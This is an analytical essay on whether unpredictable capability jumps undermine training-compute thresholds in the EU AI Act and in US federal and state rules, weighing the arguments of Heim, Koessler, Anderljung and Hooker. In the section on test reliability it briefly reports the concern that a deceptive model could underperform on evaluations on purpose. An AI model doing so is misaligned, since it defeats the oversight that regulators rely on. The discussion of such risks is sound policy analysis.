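# Do unpredictable capability jumps undermine training-compute thresholds in AI regulation?

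## What training-compute thresholds measure and what they trigger in law

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law or an executive order, above which the developer training an artificial-intelligence model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents and guarding the model against theft. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. President Biden set it at 10^26 in an executive order of October 2023, since revoked, and California's legislature later wrote the same figure into a statute. These rules mainly concern general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which one company trains on a very large body of text and other data and many other companies then build into products.

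Supporters of compute thresholds cite unpredictability as a reason to have them, while critics cite it as a reason they fail. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, argues that the largest training runs deserve scrutiny because larger models may have dangerous abilities that nobody has observed in existing ones. According to Ansari's (2026) summary in *Beyond Training*, the critic Sara Hooker holds that the relation between training compute and risk is not stable, so a threshold based on a stable relation will pick out the wrong models. To judge whether the two camps mean the same thing by unpredictability, we need to know what the threshold measures and what follows in law when a model passes it.

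### What the number counts

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or parts of words), has it predict the next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A FLOP count is a total, like the distance a car has travelled, while a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A thousand such chips at full speed would need about a year to reach 10^25. In practice chips idle part of the time,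 and a developer who gets half the theoretical speed would need two thousand chips to finish in the same time.

There is a shortcut that does not require any knowledge of the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give it as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the structure of the calculation. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Working backwards from the error to find out how to correct each parameter costs about twice as much again, so that two operations and four more make six.

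Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. With 4 trillion tokens, the same model would have stayed just under the European threshold; to reach the American one, it would have needed about 41 trillion. The tenfold gap between the thresholds is smaller than it looks because training compute grows quickly. Heim and Koessler estimate that it has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that pace the largest runs grow tenfold in about twenty months.

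The shortcut holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so entering the total number of parameters in the formula overstates their training compute. The Commission therefore also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed per chip and the share of that peak achieved. In one of its examples, a small language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on NVIDIA H100s. At half the chips' peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

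Developers train models in stages, and the compute total depends on which stages are counted. Pre-training is the long main run on broad data, in which the model acquires most of its general knowledge. Post-training is any later training, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the developer's software rewards the better ones. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses to produce an answer. A single request uses very little compared with a training run, but over the life of a popular product, inference can use far more compute than training did. In his September 2026 survey of threshold regimes, Ansari found none that attached a duty to inference compute.

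Whether post-training compute should count toward a threshold is disputed. Heim and Koessler would exclude it, for three reasons. First, the established formulas relating compute to performance use pre-training compute, which they argue leaves no empirical basis for a threshold on the total. Second, fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Third, developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep remeasuring its compute. The European legislators chose to count post-training compute. Heim and Koessler's second argument is the most likely to become outdated, since it depends on how developers divided their budgets in 2024.

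### From operations to risk

Regulators use training compute as an indirect proxy for danger. Compute helps predict a model's loss, loss helps predict its capabilities, and capabilities help predict its risk, but each prediction is less reliable than the one before it.

Loss is a model's average prediction error on text it is tested on, and lower is better. It falls with more compute in a remarkably regular way, and a scaling law is a fitted formula that describes the fall. A common form, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, is

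L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, P and D are again parameters and training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from smaller training runs, then use the formula to forecast the loss of a much larger model before training it. The constants hold only for a given design and training method, so a better method changes them. The formula also depends on P and D separately, while the legal count depends only on their product. A developer can therefore use 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on a badly chosen combination, e.g. a huge model trained on too little text, and get a worse loss than a competitor who used less compute.

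A capability is the ability to do a concrete task, such as passing a professional examination, writing a program that runs, or finding a security flaw in someone else's program. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* strictly distinguishes capability from loss. The distinction matters because capability generally rises with training compute, but not smoothly or predictably, partly because it occasionally leaps and partly because later improvements such as fine-tuning can add capability with very little compute. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so two models with the same loss may differ a good deal on the very small part of that text that matters to a regulator worried about biological weapons.

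How much risk a model's capabilities create depends on factors that can't be measured by examining the model alone. According to *Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depend on the tools it can access, how its developer releases it, and whether users can remove its guardrails. Heim and Koessler add the number and skill of the people who would misuse it, and how well society can absorb an attack. The same model may be fairly harmless when offered through a monitored service but much more dangerous as a free download.

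Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. They still favour a threshold, but as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply and selects models for closer examination without deciding what safeguards they need. The procedures in existing laws show how far those laws confine the threshold to that role.

### The European presumption

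The AI Act regime uses compute thresholds at two levels, which are easy to confuse. The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act itself, and helps companies determine whether they have a general-purpose model. A model above that threshold probably is one if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The criterion is only indicative. A system trained with 10^24 FLOP does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech or only play chess. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities when discussing this lower threshold, but considers it the most suitable approach for now.

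The higher threshold is in the Act itself and separates ordinary general-purpose models from those "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, a model belongs to the stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities". A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them unless its provider shows otherwise. (The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name.) The legal test is therefore capability, and exceeding the compute threshold shifts the burden of proof to the provider.

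The presumption concerns high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition compares a model with its competitors and doesn't list dangerous skills, and the Commission has confirmed that it does not take the phrase to mean a fixed level. The standard therefore rises as the field advances, while the compute threshold stays the same until someone amends it. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B was close to the frontier in mid-2024 and would not be today, but a provider releasing a new model of that size would still be well over the threshold and would have to argue against the presumption.

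Under Article 52 (text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Notification can therefore happen before the model exists. Large training runs require planning and an advance allocation of chips (Recital 112), so the provider knows roughly how much compute it will use. The Commission expects an estimate before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its actual use throughout the life of the model. In a short notification, the provider gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the estimate.

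With its notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, but the guidelines leave limited room for this. The provider must supply evidence that manifestly calls the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, as well as results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because a company that says its model is dangerous but well contained has described a model with systemic risk. It can use the containment later to meet its duties. Those duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the provider is released from the duties from that day on, but must notify again if the facts change substantially.

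For a model still in training, the Commission says such evidence should include the capabilities the provider anticipates, for instance benchmark results forecast from scaling analyses. This has some bearing on the dispute about surprise, because a provider seeking to leave the stricter class before release has to predict what its model will be able to do, and the Commission has to judge whether the prediction is sound. Rebutting the presumption at that stage therefore depends heavily on forecasts, though the presumption itself does not require them.

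Some dangerous models will fall on the other side of the line. A missed model, as the term is used here, is a dangerous model that lies below the threshold and so escapes the duties. For such cases the Commission may designate a model as one with systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria are in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya has published as *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. They are, in short:

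- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the amount of training compute (or stand-ins for it, such as cost, time or energy);
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as a named example;
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including autonomy and access to tools;
- the number of registered end-users, and reach in the EU market, which counts as high from 10,000 registered business users upwards.

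Compute is thus one of several considerations here, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could well qualify if its test results were alarming. Designation is slower than the presumption, however, because somebody has to notice the model and assemble the evidence. The provider's duties then begin only when it learns of the decision, whereas for a model above the compute threshold they begin when the model meets the condition. A designated provider can ask for reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must give reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission also uses designation against a provider that should have notified it and did not, in which case the duties apply retroactively and the provider may be fined. The Commission must publish a list of all models in the stricter class and keep it up to date.

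*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the provider's duties. A provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and document that testing. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay along with possible corrective measures, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The mitigations a provider must adopt depend on the risks it finds, and the article prescribes no particular safeguard just because a model has passed 10^25. This makes the threshold close to the initial filter that Heim and Koessler have in mind. Cybersecurity is perhaps the exception, since the provider must secure the model whatever its evaluations find.

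These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year, but it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

### How the Commission counts, and who may change the number

A legal threshold needs rules about which compute counts, and these rules settle some cases that the number alone does not. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, which covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model). The Commission's guidelines give the details, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

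The general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate them all to find those ten. If it merges several existing models into one, it adds up the training compute for each. The total excludes compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, and research that taught the developer's staff something but didn't feed directly into the model. It also excludes compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download.

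The most consequential exemption is for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, the parent. The compute used to train the parent does not count towards the small model. A developer could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent and a small fraction of that to train its imitator, and the imitator would fall below the threshold even if it retained much of the parent's ability. There is a practical case for the exemption, since the company doing the distilling may not know how much compute the parent took, but the exemption fits poorly with the general rule.

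Estimates may be off by up to 30% either way, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may really have used 1.04 × 10^25 and be over the threshold. With training compute growing fourfold a year, an error of that size is equivalent to only about ten weeks of growth, and Heim and Koessler likewise consider the exact method of measurement a minor issue. Reliance on companies' own figures is a more serious weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all depend on self-reported numbers and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

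A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be around 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the threshold for an entire model. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning used 1% to 14% of the original compute, so few modifiers of large models would have exceeded the one-third limit.

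Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold without a new statute, by delegated act (a form of secondary legislation), and add benchmarks and other indicators. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the 10^25 threshold applies "initially" and is meant to capture the most advanced models at a given time. In July 2026 the EU adopted a package of changes to the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The threshold is still 10^25 in the text of Article 51 that takes account of those changes.

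It is unclear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered, partly because that depends on its aim. Erben and colleagues, whose proposal Ansari reports, recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. This makes sense if the aim is to single out the most advanced models, because those models now use more compute. If the aim is to catch models above a certain level of danger, there is a reason to lower it, because algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of compute buys) improves over time, so equally dangerous models can be trained with fewer operations. Heim and Koessler note considerations on both sides. The Act's definition supports the first aim, while its list of risks supports the second.

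### The American numbers

The United States was first to set a threshold, in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", roughly general-purpose models with abilities that could threaten security, the economy or public health. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists three such abilities named in the order: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical criteria for which models companies had to report. Until then, it set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, and at 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data such as DNA. The drafters evidently thought that a biological model trained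 with a thousandth of the compute could still be worth knowing about, and that the same amount of compute can matter more in some fields than in others.

Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about ongoing and planned training, describe how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters), and share the results of red-teaming, in which experts try to elicit harmful behaviour. Heim and Koessler regard these duties, too, as mostly consistent with an initial filter. They were lighter than the European duties, since they essentially required companies only to inform the government. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. It is the only American entry in Ansari's September 2026 table of threshold regimes, which does not cover the states. No federal statute has put a compute threshold in its place.

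The states have gone further. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that summer. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and undergo yearly audits. It would also have treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a new covered model, a stricter rule for modified models than the Commission later adopted. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

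A year later he signed a narrower bill by the same senator, SB 53. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model when it deploys it and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. SB 53 also adds a revenue condition, under which only developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and handling catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended, is now close to the Californian model. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

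| Instrument | Number | What it counts | Second condition | Main duties | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51–55 | 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training, post-training and non-public synthetic data | None; the provider can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the line | Notify, evaluate, mitigate systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
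| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Operations used in training | None on revenue or cost | Report training plans, security measures and red-team results to the government | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Original training, with a separate count for fine-tuning | Training cost above $100 million (lower for fine-tuning) | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits, incident reports | Never law; Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
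| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Original training and later modifications | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only | Model reports and incident reports; for large developers also a published risk framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Operations used in training | Revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |

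SB 53 combines its compute threshold with a revenue condition. A small company with a model above the compute threshold has to report on it but doesn't need a risk framework, even though the company's low revenue doesn't make the model safer. Under the AI Act, a company's size doesn't affect whether its model falls into the stricter class.

### The reasons in the texts

The legal texts contain surprisingly little about unpredictability, given how central it is to the debate. The fullest statement is in the preamble to the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. The legislators wrote there that the full range of a model's capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market" or once other companies have begun to work with it. This wording does not rule out that a developer could learn most of what matters beforehand, and it does not mention capabilities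 appearing suddenly as models grow. Even a model whose abilities improved steadily with compute could have uses that nobody thought to test for until millions of people tried it.

The next sentence of the recital justifies counting operations on a different ground: when the Act entered into force, cumulative compute was "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. The legislators also required thresholds and benchmarks to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk, which would be an odd requirement if they had believed capability to be largely unforeseeable. They allowed for errors in the approximation through rebuttal, designation and amendment. But the text justifies the choice of compute mainly by its correlation with capability, and uncertainty about what a model can do adds little to that justification.

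Executive Order 14110 was based on dangerous abilities, and covered both models that already had them and models that someone could easily modify to acquire them. Its drafters did not cite sudden capability jumps as a reason for this. Californian politicians have been more explicit about what compute thresholds may miss. In his veto message on SB 1047, Governor Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary, but it kept the 10^26 threshold.

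## The case that unpredictability is a reason to regulate by compute

The fullest argument from unpredictability to compute thresholds comes from a white paper and not from any of the laws. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed rules for "frontier" models, by which they meant highly capable general-purpose models that could severely threaten public safety. The paper has 24 listed authors, among them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. One is Sara Hooker, who published her criticism of compute thresholds a year later. (Being listed did not commit anyone to every claim in the paper.)

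"Frontier AI Regulation" describes three problems that make frontier models hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, which the paper calls the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after release. And models spread quickly: Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted its weights on several websites. These problems make each other worse. A developer that doesn't know about a capability can't build a safeguard against it, and by the time anyone discovers it, criminals or hostile governments may have their own copy of the model. The paper therefore recommends that oversight begin during development.

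### What is unexpected

Anderljung and colleagues give modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples of capabilities that improved sharply over a small range of training compute.

The paper also covers other kinds of surprise. A general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all, so it may have an ability that its developer never looked for. Users found that models solve more problems when told to reason step by step. Models also do much better with a calculator and a search engine, and customers can fine-tune them on specialist data. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

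Of these surprises, only the sharp jumps are obviously connected to the size of the training run. Giving a model a search engine adds nothing to its training compute, and a small model can also have abilities nobody tested for. The other surprises are good reasons to test models before release and monitor them afterwards, as the paper recommends, but they would be equally good reasons if the law selected models by something other than compute.

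Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues had argued in 2023 that the sharp jumps are a "mirage" caused by the way researchers score answers. If only an exactly correct answer earns a point, a model that gets steadily closer to it will score zero for a long time and then seem to improve all at once. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. A passenger in a self-driving car cares whether it crashes, and a wrong answer to a sum is wrong however close it comes. They also reply that a forecaster would have to choose the right measure of partial success in advance. An answer to a mathematical problem might count as nearly right if the number is close, or if the model made only one mistake in the working, and different choices lead to different forecasts.

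The reply about forecasting matters more for regulation, because a regulator with a good forecast could prepare for a sharp jump but could still be unprepared for a gradual rise that nobody predicted. But the reply depends on how well researchers could forecast in 2023, and the paper also calls for more work on prediction. If that work succeeded, this part of the paper's case would become weaker.

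### From not knowing to counting operations

The white paper's definition covers models that *could* have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, not only those that do. The paper's position was that no general-purpose model had such capabilities at the time, so a regulator waiting for proof would have had nothing to regulate. It argued that because nobody could reliably predict which models would be dangerous, and existing models were already quite capable, it was prudent to assume that the next generation of leading models could be. As an initial way to find those models, it suggested looking at training runs above some very large amount of compute, perhaps larger than any run up to then, and gave 10^26 FLOP as an example.

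The authors assume that danger is most likely to appear in the leading models, and they use compute to recognise those models. They acknowledge that a developer can also reach the frontier with better data or new algorithms.

An appendix gives a more practical reason for using compute. If the rules apply during development, a company has to know before training whether they will cover its model. It can't learn this from test results, because there is no model to test yet. That leaves the ingredients of training, which are data, algorithms and compute, and compute is the easiest of these to express as a number. The appendix identifies no rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous and makes no definite recommendation, but it discusses several options. One is a compute threshold that falls over time by a formula to allow for improving algorithms, much as some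 sums of money in American law rise with inflation.

Another option is to regulate only models likely to surpass the most capable models that have proved safe. The regulated group would shrink as regulators cleared more models. But it is hard to judge which new models will surpass the old ones. Suppose a regulator has cleared model A, and a developer plans model B with less compute and less data but a more efficient algorithm. B looks weaker judging by its compute and data, but it may turn out stronger. The paper concludes that B may be risky simply because it is different.

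### The argument in steps

Later supporters kept this line of reasoning and added to it. In its strongest form, it goes like this:

1. Some future general-purpose models may be capable enough to cause, or help people cause, severe harm on a large scale.
2. Nobody can reliably predict before training which models these will be.
3. Discovering the danger after release may be too late, because nobody can recall the copies.
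4. Regulators therefore need a way to select models early, if possible before training.
5. Examining every model thoroughly would cost too much.
6. New dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute.
7. Regulators should therefore examine the models above a high compute threshold, and decide what safeguards they need on the basis of the results.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 article from the AI news site Transformer, argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest training runs, a claim that is often left implicit. Its reasons are that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute and that the big companies were planning still larger runs. The article is about "anticipated" risks, such as a model that helps an amateur build a biological weapon. Regulators already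 know what these dangers are but are uncertain about when they will arrive, which is a milder sort of unpredictability than a danger nobody has thought of.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold past which regulators presume a higher risk of dangerous capabilities, especially unknown ones. The paper says that forecasts and tests should find many capabilities before release, but raises the concern that some will slip through. It also says that compute tracks performance "with occasional surprising leaps". The word "occasional" matters because if leaps were the rule, a regulator could infer little about a model's abilities from its compute.

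The same article also lists abrupt leaps among the limitations of compute thresholds. Both points can be right, because regulators are already watching a model above the threshold if it turns out to be surprisingly capable, but they are not watching models below it. The protection a threshold gives therefore depends on whether most surprises come from models above or below it.

### Why a filter can use a crude measure

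Lennart Heim is an author of both that article and the paper with Leonie Koessler, as the article's author list shows, so the two are not independent endorsements. Heim and Koessler give six features that recommend training compute:

- It correlates with capability and therefore with risk.
- It is cheap to calculate.
- Developers can't easily reduce it without making the model worse, whereas they can train a model to do badly on a particular test.
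- They can estimate it before training.
- A cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.
- It rises with cost, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. (In 2024 they put the price of computing for a final training run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million.)

Only the first feature concerns danger. The others make compute thresholds convenient to administer, and would do so even if capabilities were perfectly predictable. Some of them also depend on the legal rules for counting compute, as the Commission's exemption for distillation shows.

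Heim and Koessler concede that compute is only weakly linked to danger, so they match the duties to the quality of the measure. A crude measure should trigger only cheap, provisional duties, and a regulator should have better evidence before imposing expensive or lasting ones. The threshold is then meant to let regulators see what companies are building and to make companies spend enough on understanding their own models. It may also trigger some precautions, such as protection against theft, provided that the company can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

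Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what to examine closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and investigates thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler draw both comparisons, which make training compute look slightly better than it is, because the amount of a contaminant and the number of people on a platform are part of the hazard itself, while training compute is only evidence about a model's abilities.

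A filter can work even with weak evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose developers train a thousand models in a year, ten of them above the threshold, and exactly one of the thousand is dangerous. If each large model is a hundred times as likely as each small one to be the dangerous model, then each large model has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. That is too low to justify a ban, which would be a mistake 19 times out of 20, but high enough to justify a few weeks of testing, after which the regulator can release the harmless models from further duties.

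In this example, the ten large models include the dangerous one only about half the time. Otherwise it is among the 990 that nobody tests, so the error goes uncorrected. If the filter selects a harmless model, testing can correct that error. A filter can therefore select many harmless models, but it has to be fairly reliable at catching dangerous ones.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest exempting all models below about 10^26 FLOP, as an example of how to exempt models with no reasonable probability of dangerous capabilities. This amounts to a confident prediction about nearly every model in the world, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that dangerous capabilities are unpredictable. They soften the exemption by proposing minimal rules for releasing the weights of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, since someone else could train those models further. *The Role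 of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests a safety buffer because improvements after training can be worth 5 to 30 times the original compute. A thirtyfold buffer below 10^26 would put the threshold at about 3 × 10^24, lower than the European one. Any such margin reduces the number of dangerous models missed but subjects more harmless ones to the rules.

### Would unpredictability favour testing every model?

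If the dangerous model in the example were equally likely to be any of the thousand, the ten largest would include it 1% of the time, and the regulator would do just as well picking ten models at random. Unpredictability alone is therefore a reason to examine every model, and supporters of compute thresholds need further arguments for examining only the largest.

Their main argument is cost. Requiring every new model to be tested for dangerous capabilities would ruin many start-ups, according to Transformer, and would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk. The concern about start-ups is serious, although it would weaken if testing became cheap. The objection to wasteful testing holds only if regulators can foresee which models are harmless, which requires danger to be fairly predictable at the lower end of the compute range.

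Supporters also argue that a company should secure a dangerous model while training it, because a thief can steal the weights before anyone has finished testing it. Tests cannot identify which models need this protection before the models exist. This argument doesn't seem to depend on where dangers appear first, but it applies only to duties that begin before or during training, which excludes most evaluation because that requires a working model.

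Another argument is that tests are unreliable. Heim and Koessler point out that evaluators can rarely prove that a model lacks a capability, that small changes in a question's wording can change the result a lot, and that a company could choose tests its model will fail, or a deceptive model could underperform on purpose. They also considered capability forecasts too unreliable to replace tests, because forecasters disagreed so much. These problems count against using test results to decide which models the law covers, but they also count against the later stage of Heim and Koessler's own scheme, in which test results decide what safeguards a model needs. A supporter of the scheme can answer that experts can examine ten models far more thoroughly than a thousand, for example by fine-tuning each one to bring out hidden abilities. I think that answer is right, but it is again an argument about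 the cost of testing.

The main reasons to prefer compute are therefore the cost of testing and the claim that new dangers appear first in the largest training runs. Unpredictability is instead a reason for regulators to act before they have proof that any particular model is dangerous.

### Thresholds as a precaution

Heim and Koessler write that regulators impose these duties because models might be very risky, without being sure that they are. They think it is most important to cover models above the frontier, which may have unprecedented dangerous capabilities that are hard to predict. In mid-2024 they placed that region at 10^26 to 10^27 operations. On this reading, people have used and tested models trained with less compute than the threshold, but nobody yet knows what models above it can do.

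A precautionary threshold should rise as experience accumulates. Transformer describes a threshold set between the compute used for GPT-4 and the compute expected for GPT-5. If tests of models above that threshold found nothing dangerous, regulators could raise it and wait for the next generation. The threshold would not have to correspond to a fixed amount of danger. This is part of Heim and Koessler's reply to Hooker, whose critique they say lacks nuance about what thresholds are for.

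The precautionary reading requires models below the line to resemble those people have already examined. The example of models A and B is a problem for supporters because a model trained with a familiar amount of compute by an unfamiliar method is also outside people's experience. A regulator who finds nothing wrong at 10^25 in one year has learned something about that year's methods, but can't assume that the same amount of compute will always be safe.

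### Restatements since 2024

Heim later co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that proposed raising the European threshold to 10^26. He and his co-authors still call training compute the best available proxy for potential capabilities before deployment. But they concede that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, as developers gain more from synthetic data and from letting models reason at length before they answer. They would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, whereas Heim and Koessler had wanted to count only pre-training. They add that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

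Their main advice is to use thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a particular level of capability. This goal is less ambitious but easier to defend, because compute only has to put models in roughly the right order. However, a ranking doesn't protect against dangerous abilities that spread to less advanced models. If the most advanced model of one year has a dangerous ability, a developer in thirtieth place may be able to reproduce it two years later and escape scrutiny. Transformer explicitly leaves that problem aside and defends thresholds only as a way to catch dangerous capabilities when they first emerge. Using a ranking makes the case for thresholds depend even more on new dangers appearing first in the most advanced models.

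Other recent work disagrees on how well training compute still identifies the most capable models. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, from the research centre where Heim and Koessler wrote their paper, warns that the assumptions behind thresholds "may be breaking down" as developers turn to inference compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that total training compute may become a "progressively worse proxy" for capability as reasoning training takes up a larger share of it. But Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget. He considers thresholds still viable, though he calls the evidence mixed. He used general benchmarks, such as sets of hard science and mathematics questions, so his results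 are only indirect evidence on whether dangerous abilities appear first in the largest training runs.

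## The case that unpredictability defeats any compute number

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She agrees with their supporters that nobody can reliably say which abilities will appear at which scale, but concludes that a regulator who can't predict what 10^26 operations will produce has no grounds for choosing that number. Hooker is also listed as an author of "Frontier AI Regulation", which doesn't necessarily mean that she had changed her mind.

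Hooker wrote the essay while she was head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Cohere's policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on her essay and adds that thresholds could divert safety staff from near-term harms. It is unclear whether thresholds would help or hurt the company's business, since a high threshold would spare firms that train smaller models.

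The essay combines two arguments that are better considered separately. The placement argument is that nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, so any particular number is arbitrary. The relevance argument is that small models now beat much larger ones, so compute no longer tracks capability and no number would work. Better forecasts or regular revision could repair a threshold if only the placement argument is right, but if the relevance argument is right, regulators need to measure something other than compute.

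### Where to put the number

Hooker writes that a fixed threshold would ideally reflect a scientific consensus about the scale at which particular risks begin. None of the policies she examined explained why its drafters chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than a larger or smaller number. The drafters can't have found these numbers by studying dangerous models, because in July 2024 no known model exceeded 10^26 and only a handful exceeded 10^25. Larger models do produce more toxic text and are more likely to memorise and leak private data, but researchers had found both effects in models far below the thresholds.

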